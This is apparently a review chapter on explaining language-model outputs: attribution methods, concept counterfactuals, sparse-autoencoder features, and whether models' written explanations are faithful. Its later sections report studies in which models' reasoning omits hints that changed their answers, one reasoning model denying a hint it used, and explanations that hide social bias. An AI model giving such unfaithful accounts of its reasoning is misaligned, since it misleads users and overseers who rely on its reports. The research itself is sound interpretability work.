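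*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens and compared the damage with that from similar replacements elsewhere. In some cases the reasoning read plausibly but had almost no influence of its own. Models trained specifically to reason tended to depend on their written reasoning more than larger models without that training.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step of the reasoning, makes the model continue from there, and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer also varies with the difficulty of the task. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost all solutions to hard competition problems, but less often in solutions to easier problems.

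A model's written reasoning can carry an influence to the answer without mentioning it, so it is one question whether the reasoning affects the answer and another whether it accurately reports what influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) split a hint's effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. The second part was substantial even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

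## Can tone, theme or style be attributed to part of a document?

A letter can sound hostile even if no sentence in it is openly rude. Suppose a model classifies a 20-sentence letter as hostile or not, and each sentence adds 0.3 to the log-odds of "hostile", starting from 0. The total is 6, which is a probability of 99.75%. Removing any one sentence lowers this only to 99.67%, and removing ten still leaves it at 95%. A method that scores each sentence by how much its removal lowers the probability would therefore give every sentence a score near zero.

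With log-odds as the target score, each sentence gets 0.3. A heat map of these scores would colour the whole letter the same pale shade, and it would look the same if the model had reacted to the letter's topic or formality. Heat maps show where the evidence is, but not which property it is evidence for. This is why, as Madsen and colleagues noted, they can hardly convey that an argument is circular.

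### Finding evidence spread over many words

Better token scores can at least help to find scattered evidence. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduced Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) in a paper of the same name and tested it on the sentiment of film reviews.

To get an answer's logit, the network multiplies its final list of numbers by a fixed list for that answer, and LTP carries this fixed list backwards through the network. At each layer it calculates a new list, the effective target, which plays the same role for the numbers at that layer. When it reaches the input,

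score of token t = eₜ · gₜ,

where eₜ is the token's embedding and gₜ is the effective target at its position. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is.

LTP passes credit back through the model along two kinds of pathway. Content pathways, such as the values in attention, carry information. Control pathways, such as the queries and keys, determine how much of it gets through. Suppose a neuron multiplies a content of 4 by a gate of 0.5 and so adds 2 to the logit. LTP passes 1 back through the content pathway and 1 through the gate. It also splits credit equally between content and control in attention, but it treats the softmax approximately, so the scores don't add up exactly to the logit.

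Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores by replacing token embeddings with zeros. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the probability of the right answer when they kept only the top-scoring tokens, minus its probability when they zeroed those tokens, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
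| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Average attention nearly matched LTP on questions about a paragraph, where the answer usually depends on a few words, but all the other methods did much worse than LTP on film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues think LTP does better because it collects evidence from both content and control pathways. A separate run on film reviews supports this: LTP scored 38.3 when the two were weighted equally, 27.4 with content alone and 6.5 with control alone.

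In the film reviews, blanking out random tokens left the right answer with 84% of its original probability on average, and blanking out LTP's top tokens left it with 69%. These drops may be small partly because the model was choosing between only two labels, so even a guess would often be right.

LTP's lead on spread-out evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The reviews were 200 to 500 characters long, the length of a paragraph rather than a document. On Llama-2-7B, the only other model with film-review results, average attention did better than LTP (31.9 against 26.3). The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP, the method LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from. LTP still produces a heat map, so readers have to work out for themselves what the highlighted words have in common.

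### Changing one property of a text

A concept explanation names the property first and then measures its effect. ConceptX does this only for single content words, but the concept can also be something broader, such as good service in a restaurant review. To measure its effect, someone rewrites the review so that only the service changes, and runs the model on both versions:

effect of service = f(rewritten review) − f(original review).

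For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". If the model's rating rises from four stars to five, the effect of the change is one star. The rewrite can change as many sentences as necessary, so the method also works for a property that runs through a whole document.

The example comes from Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, who built a dataset of such pairs. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 real restaurant reviews to change the food, service, ambiance or noise, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Other workers checked the edits and rated each text from one to five stars. The table shows the average change in rating, in stars, when a concept went from negative to positive:

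| Concept | BERT classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT ranked the concepts in the same order as people did, but was more sensitive to service and ambiance than they were. This may be because good service and good food often go together in real reviews, and BERT learned to treat a friendly waiter as a sign of good food.

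Such correlations also mean that comparing existing reviews that praise the service with those that criticise it doesn't isolate the effect of service. Suppose a model adds two stars for good food and one for good service. If the food is good in 80% of the reviews that praise the service and in 30% of those that criticise it, the average ratings differ by 1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 stars. This is twice the real effect of service, because one of the two stars comes from the food.

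Abraham and colleagues used their dataset to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without using the edited review. Most of them, including a version of Shapley values for concepts, did not beat a simple baseline. The baseline compares the model's output for the original review with its output for another real review that has the desired combination of concepts, such as good food and good service.

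In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) got much lower error by having ChatGPT write the edited review. The prompt named the concept to change and those to keep fixed. The error averaged 0.30 across five sentiment models, against 0.58 for the baseline and 0.66 when the review was compared with a random one that had the new value of the concept.

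They also developed a method, up to 1,000 times faster, that searches existing reviews for a good match. They trained an embedding model to place each review close to correct rewritings of it and far from rewritings that changed the wrong concept. The method's error was 0.52 with one match and 0.46 with the average of ten. Both errors are lower than the baseline's but much higher than rewriting's, since real reviews rarely differ from the original only in what they say about service.

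### Tests with known effects

Each human-written edit in *CEBaB* is only one way the review could have changed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead wrote equations for how concepts affect each other, and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into text. To find what a text would have been if one concept had been different, they changed that concept, recalculated everything that depends on it and generated the text again, keeping the same story template and background facts about the writer.

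The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average 311 to 351 words, much longer than the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measured the error in the estimated effect and order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on an output. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on order-faithfulness.

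The best method searched for similar texts using a small model trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness 0.74. Rewriting by a language model had done very well on restaurant reviews, but here its error was 0.55 and its order-faithfulness 0.49. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, but that this doesn't mean they can predict how the text would have turned out under the rules.

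The winning method may also have had an advantage with some models. Its error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa, a small model trained on the same task, but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o, which had no such training. The next best method's error for GPT-4o was slightly higher, at 0.52.

The right rewriting also depends on the question. In the rules for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. Changing the gender can therefore change the degree mentioned in the statement, and the measured effect then includes the degree's effect on the model's output. Someone checking whether the model discriminates by gender would probably want a rewriting that changes the gender but keeps the degree fixed.

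### Who chooses the concepts?

All these tests start from a list of concepts. If nobody thinks to include sarcasm, no experiment will show that the model reacted to it. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, had the model propose the concepts itself:

1. The model labels a set of texts, then looks at small batches with different labels and suggests concepts that distinguish them.
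2. It marks which labels, if any, each concept supports in each text. The program drops concepts that rarely help to tell the labels apart.
3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, trying to change one concept at a time. The program keeps a rewriting only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.
4. A separate algorithm uses the results to draw a graph of which concepts influence each other and the final label.

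On the symptom posts from *LIBERTy*, Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b all produced much the same concepts, which matched the symptoms in the rules. On real film reviews, each model produced different concepts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason differently. That may be true, but they extracted the concepts only once per model, and they acknowledge that batching the reviews differently might have produced other concepts.

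They tested the graphs by predicting each model's labels from the concepts that the graph linked directly to the label. On film reviews, these predictions were 80% to 84% accurate, compared with 75% to 78% for other sets of concepts. The graph helped a little, but a concept can predict a label without causing it. The same model also proposed the concepts, marked them and rewrote the texts, so if it misunderstood "pacing", the mistake could affect every step. A list of concepts may not be reusable either. When the task was to choose the better of two answers, the researchers needed a separate graph for each question, because the qualities of a good answer about nutrition mostly don't carry over to answers about programming.

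### Looking for features inside the model

Instead of asking a model for concepts, researchers can look for them in its internal activity. At each position in a text, a layer of Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list, x, from a small number of features:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Here dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers for feature j, zⱼ measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to x while keeping almost all the zⱼ at zero. Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a description.

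*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) explains that these features tend to describe local wording because much of the information at a position concerns the current word and what comes next, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct each position separately. It therefore learns many features for particular words and grammatical patterns. For an outline of a blog post about car safety, the most active features included one for the word "design" but none about cars or regulations. With 128 active features per token, a 30,000-token document also has nearly four million activations, far too many to read.

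Their solution, published in June 2026, is to average the model's internal numbers over a whole message, or turn, and train the autoencoder on the average:

x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ,

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose one internal number is 2 throughout an angry letter, while another alternates between +5 and −5 as the words change. Their averages are 2 and 0, so the steady signal remains and the word-level signal disappears. Averaging can dilute a few decisive tokens, but here the aim is to lose such local detail. The training data were about 1.6 million chat messages, and each message has about 128 active features whatever its length. On the car-safety outline, the new features included automotive advice and regulatory compliance.

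Der and colleagues also tried the method on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times longer than the average training message, and reported on two of them. For a 26,920-token investment report, the turn-averaged features covered macroeconomics, which the per-token features missed. For a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged features covered graphics and machine-learning research, both of which the per-token features missed. These results are encouraging, but Der and colleagues picked the two documents by hand from about 50 and did not score the results.

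### How good are the labels?

The larger tests used 2,000 ordinary chat messages. Claude summarized each message under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. A judge model then compared two lists of feature labels and chose the one that described the message more completely. In another test, the judge used only the labels to pick the right message out of ten. Per-token features must be combined into one list per message, either by adding up each feature's activity across the tokens or by taking its highest value.

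| Features | More complete description | Right message out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Per-token, added up | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Per-token, highest value | 67.0% | 95.0% |

The turn-averaged features gave the best general descriptions, so they would suit someone who wants to know what a document is like. The per-token features were better at telling messages apart, because rare words identify a message more precisely than its tone does, and they would be more useful to someone looking for one unusual detail.

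The first result also depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's reply, a common way to control its format, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons. Without this, they won 83.1% in the same check. With a second judge, they won a majority both ways (82.7% and 62.7%). They also scored slightly higher than the added-up features (0.663 against 0.647) when the researchers compared embeddings of the labels and summaries, which needs no judge. Turn-averaged features probably describe whole messages better, though it is hard to say by how much.

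Even a label that fits the text may not describe what the feature responds to. One message incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88) and activated a turn-averaged feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues conclude that the feature identified the error. But if chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, the feature might respond to any such puzzle, whether or not the answer is right. Checking whether it is also active when the answer is 88 would help settle this.

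Other labels are more clearly misleading. The researchers looked for features that were more active when the model was told to make up facts than when it was told to be honest. The label for the top turn-averaged feature was about declining to predict uncertain future events, which is nearly the opposite of making things up.

### From a label to a cause

A model can also represent a property without using it, as Gat and colleagues point out about methods that only show what a model encodes. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might encode that a letter is formal, and a feature might correctly indicate this, even though the decision would have been the same for an informal letter.

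Der and colleagues used gradients to estimate how features influence each other and the output. In one test, they gave the model 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. They compared each paragraph's share of the total influence with its share for a neutral request. The relevant paragraph's share was higher for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share of the paragraph about mathematics rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token features did about equally well, so averaging made the graph smaller but no more accurate.

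They also added a feature's list dⱼ directly to the model's internal numbers at every position in a message and measured the effect on features in later layers. The estimated effects almost always had the right sign, but their sizes were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones. This experiment shows that the features can influence other features, but not that they changed what the model wrote.

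Rewriting the document tests the output itself, and it could also show where a property matters. Someone could write a polite version of each paragraph in the hostile letter, keeping the facts the same, and run the model on different mixtures of hostile and polite paragraphs. Shapley values would then divide the effect of the hostile tone among the paragraphs, with the polite letter as the baseline. The person would still have to decide what counts as polite. A letter that keeps switching between the two tones might also be unlike anything the model normally reads.

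## Can a model explain its own answer in words?

Someone who wants to know why a model called the letter hostile could also ask it. The answer might be that the compliments are sarcastic, or that the writer keeps returning to an old grievance. A self-explanation like this can describe a tone, a theme or an argument without a list of concepts drawn up in advance, but the reason it gives may be invented.

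### Ways to get an explanation in words

The usual way to get an explanation from a model is to ask for one after it has answered. Sun also describes systems that write their reasons first and then base their answers on them, and others that learn to produce both together.

One can instead ask the model to list the passages or sources its answer relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, told models to end each answer with a line such as "RELIED ON: your suggested answer" or "RELIED ON: none". This resembles context attribution, but the model writes the line itself, and no one removes a source to check it.

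A model can also describe a change to the input that would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, then writes that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. A doctor can check this by entering 110 and running the model again.

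A second model can put attribution scores into words. Dhaini and colleagues added this feature to their EvalxNLP software, which sends the scores to a Llama model with instructions only to describe them, so that it doesn't make up reasons. They illustrate it with "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", a review that a classifier got wrong. The description is at most as faithful as the scores, and can be less faithful, for example if the second model adds that the classifier missed the sarcasm, which no list of word scores can show. Dhaini and colleagues ran their user study before they added the feature, so there is no evidence yet that it helps.

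### Does the explanation mention a planted hint?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model is unlikely to report its real reasons, because it writes an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no separate information about how it reached its answer. This is a good reason for doubt, but it isn't conclusive, because when a model explains an answer in the same conversation, its attention can still draw on internal states from earlier in the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

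In the most common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) carried out the best-known early tests of this kind. In one, described in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), a model had to choose between two people when the text didn't settle the question. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, so a model could choose based on a stereotype and cite the evidence as its reason. Some models' explanations did hide social bias in this way.

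Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in questions given to models that write out long reasoning, and found that this reasoning often didn't mention hints the models had used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* repeated the test on the reasoning of three small models. The hint was a professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or a black square marking one of the options. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer.

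The paper argues that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. To test this, the researchers sampled many explanations for each question. In nearly 90% of cases with the professor hint, a small Gemma model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models did so in less than 50% of cases, and for the other hints, extra attempts made little difference. Incompleteness therefore explains some of the omissions but not most of them, and a user who reads only one explanation may still not learn that a hint affected the answer.

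### Can a model tell when a source mattered?

A model could pass the hint test by mentioning every hint, even those that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both omissions and false credit. They ask a question once with a user's suggested answer and four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model follows it but gives that answer at most once without it. It counts as not influential if the model doesn't follow it, or gives the same answer at least three times without it. The measure is

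balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited).

A model that always or never credits the user scores 0.5. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported scores between 0.50 and 0.66 for eleven leading models. Nine credited the user for 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited the user for 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others, which gives (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66. GPT-5 mini did so for 71% and 65%, so users could learn almost nothing from its credit about whether a suggestion had been influential.

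The researchers then trained four open models on their own answers, replacing only the "RELIED ON" line with a correct one. This raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final answer, so the training would not have helped users who saw only the answer.

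The high scores are less impressive because a simple rule, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, would score 0.76 to 0.89. The rule scores well because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. But it can't distinguish answers that the suggestion changed from answers the model would have given anyway. The trained models could partly make this distinction, but they still made errors in about one response in six, mostly by confusing agreement with influence. Training on user suggestions alone also made the models worse at crediting other sources.

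*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar goal, rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted factor only if that factor changed the decision. In both approaches, the explanations describe the retrained model, not the original one.

### Do models mention the concepts that affect them?

Most real questions contain no planted hint, so Matton and colleagues test concepts already in the question. In their example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

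The full method works like this:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove one at a time.
2. The model being tested answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the KL divergence between the answers to the rewritten and original questions.
3. GPT-4o checks how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
4. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations mention them.

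One question described two men helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The low-income man had asked for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

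The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they use a statistical model that shares information between questions. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think mentioning wealth triggered the model's safety training. The explanations never acknowledged this.

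They applied the method to 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on social bias runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The score also doesn't measure how much harm an omission could do. GPT-3.5 scored highest on social bias, but its explanations failed to mention actual bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which more often left out the effect of safety training.

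### Does the stated change alter the answer?

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested hypothetical changes on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Their datasets contained every combination of values for two to four features, such as age and education, so they could run a model on all the combinations and find the smallest change that would actually flip its answer.

When seven models were simply asked for a change that would alter an income prediction, their changes worked 97% of the time on average but were often much larger than necessary. Asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the highest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases, which meant a 10,000-square-foot house with four floors. That answer is correct, but readers learn almost nothing from it about how the model values houses.

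When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on income fell to 36%. Across the three datasets, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time. Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for a Llama model, 91% of its failed changes failed with every wording. The study's most recent models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

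A model can explain its answer about a text, such as a review or an argument, by rewriting the text so that the answer would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model to pick out the important evidence words first made its edits smaller and more like those people make. The edits were also less faithful, so someone judging the explanations by eye would have preferred the less faithful ones.

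### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

The results so far suggest that models often leave out or misjudge what affected their answers. Their explanations can still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict what it will say about another patient who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

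gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the gain was between 11% and 37% for every model tested.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help, whichever model wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply.

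Mayne, Kang and colleagues see the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model has learned to link, say, age with heart disease, and so both uses age in its prediction and mentions age in its explanation, without any insight into its own computation. Its explanation would still help people predict its answers.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were misleading, in that all five of the other models made wrong predictions when given them. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The average gain from explanations was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on predictions of diabetes.

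GPT-5.2's explanation in this example included a principle that applies to new cases, so the researchers could test it and show that it was false. A heat map might have highlighted "men" and "women", but it couldn't have expressed such a principle. However, the evidence comes mainly from yes-or-no questions about short records, so we can learn little from it about how well a model can explain its response to a long document.

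### Can scored spans make a written explanation more faithful?

Sun's 2026 thesis brings together two methods that combine attribution with written explanations. Both methods score parts of the input and use the highest-scoring parts to guide what the model writes.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced G-TEx in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They train a small model to label texts and use its attention weights to find important tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. They then add a layer that links these tokens inside a second copy of the model, and train that copy to produce both a label and an explanation. To test the explanations, they insert random adjectives into the input. If an adjective changes the label, the explanation should mention it.

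The largest reported improvement was on a common-sense task, where the share of all texts with an unfaithful explanation fell from 70.5% to 58.3%. But an explanation can count as unfaithful only if the inserted word changes the text's label. Among texts where that happened, the share fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from labels changing less often rather than from better explanations. The results were more convincing on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where guiding a T5 model with pairs of spans reduced the share among texts with changed labels from 47.7% to 33.3%.

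G-TEx also takes its important tokens from a model that only predicts labels, while a different model gives the final answer and explanation. The two models may reach the same label in different ways.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, avoid this problem with CLUE, which needs no training. It explains why a model is unsure whether evidence supports a claim:

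1. Measure the model's uncertainty as −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each verdict (supports, refutes or neutral).
2. Use attention weights to find pairs of spans that connect the claim and the pieces of evidence.
3. Have another model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Put the three highest-scoring pairs in the prompt and ask for an explanation that refers to them. In one version, also reduce the model's attention to everything else while it writes.

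The researchers tested whether explanations mention inserted words that change the model's uncertainty. Without the spans, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it ranged from −0.13 to −0.03. Adding the spans and adjusting the attention raised it to between 0.02 and 0.10. Even at 0.10, whether a word is mentioned accounts for only about 1% of the variation in its effect. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the span pairs in the prompt.

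Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt. A CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% of the time for helpfulness. Random ranking would give 67%, so CLUE did only slightly better than chance.

These results suggest that scored spans do more to tie an explanation to the text than to make it faithful. The spans come from attention, which is a poor measure of influence. In a separate comparison, Sun found that pairs of spans matched people's highlights well but did less well on comprehensiveness, the test that removes the highlighted text. An explanation can also quote the right spans but misstate how they affected the answer. Sun also notes the objection that tests with inserted words may measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other.

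A more direct test would remove the spans cited in an explanation. If a conflict between two passages made the model uncertain, removing one of the passages should reduce its uncertainty more than removing a random span of the same length.
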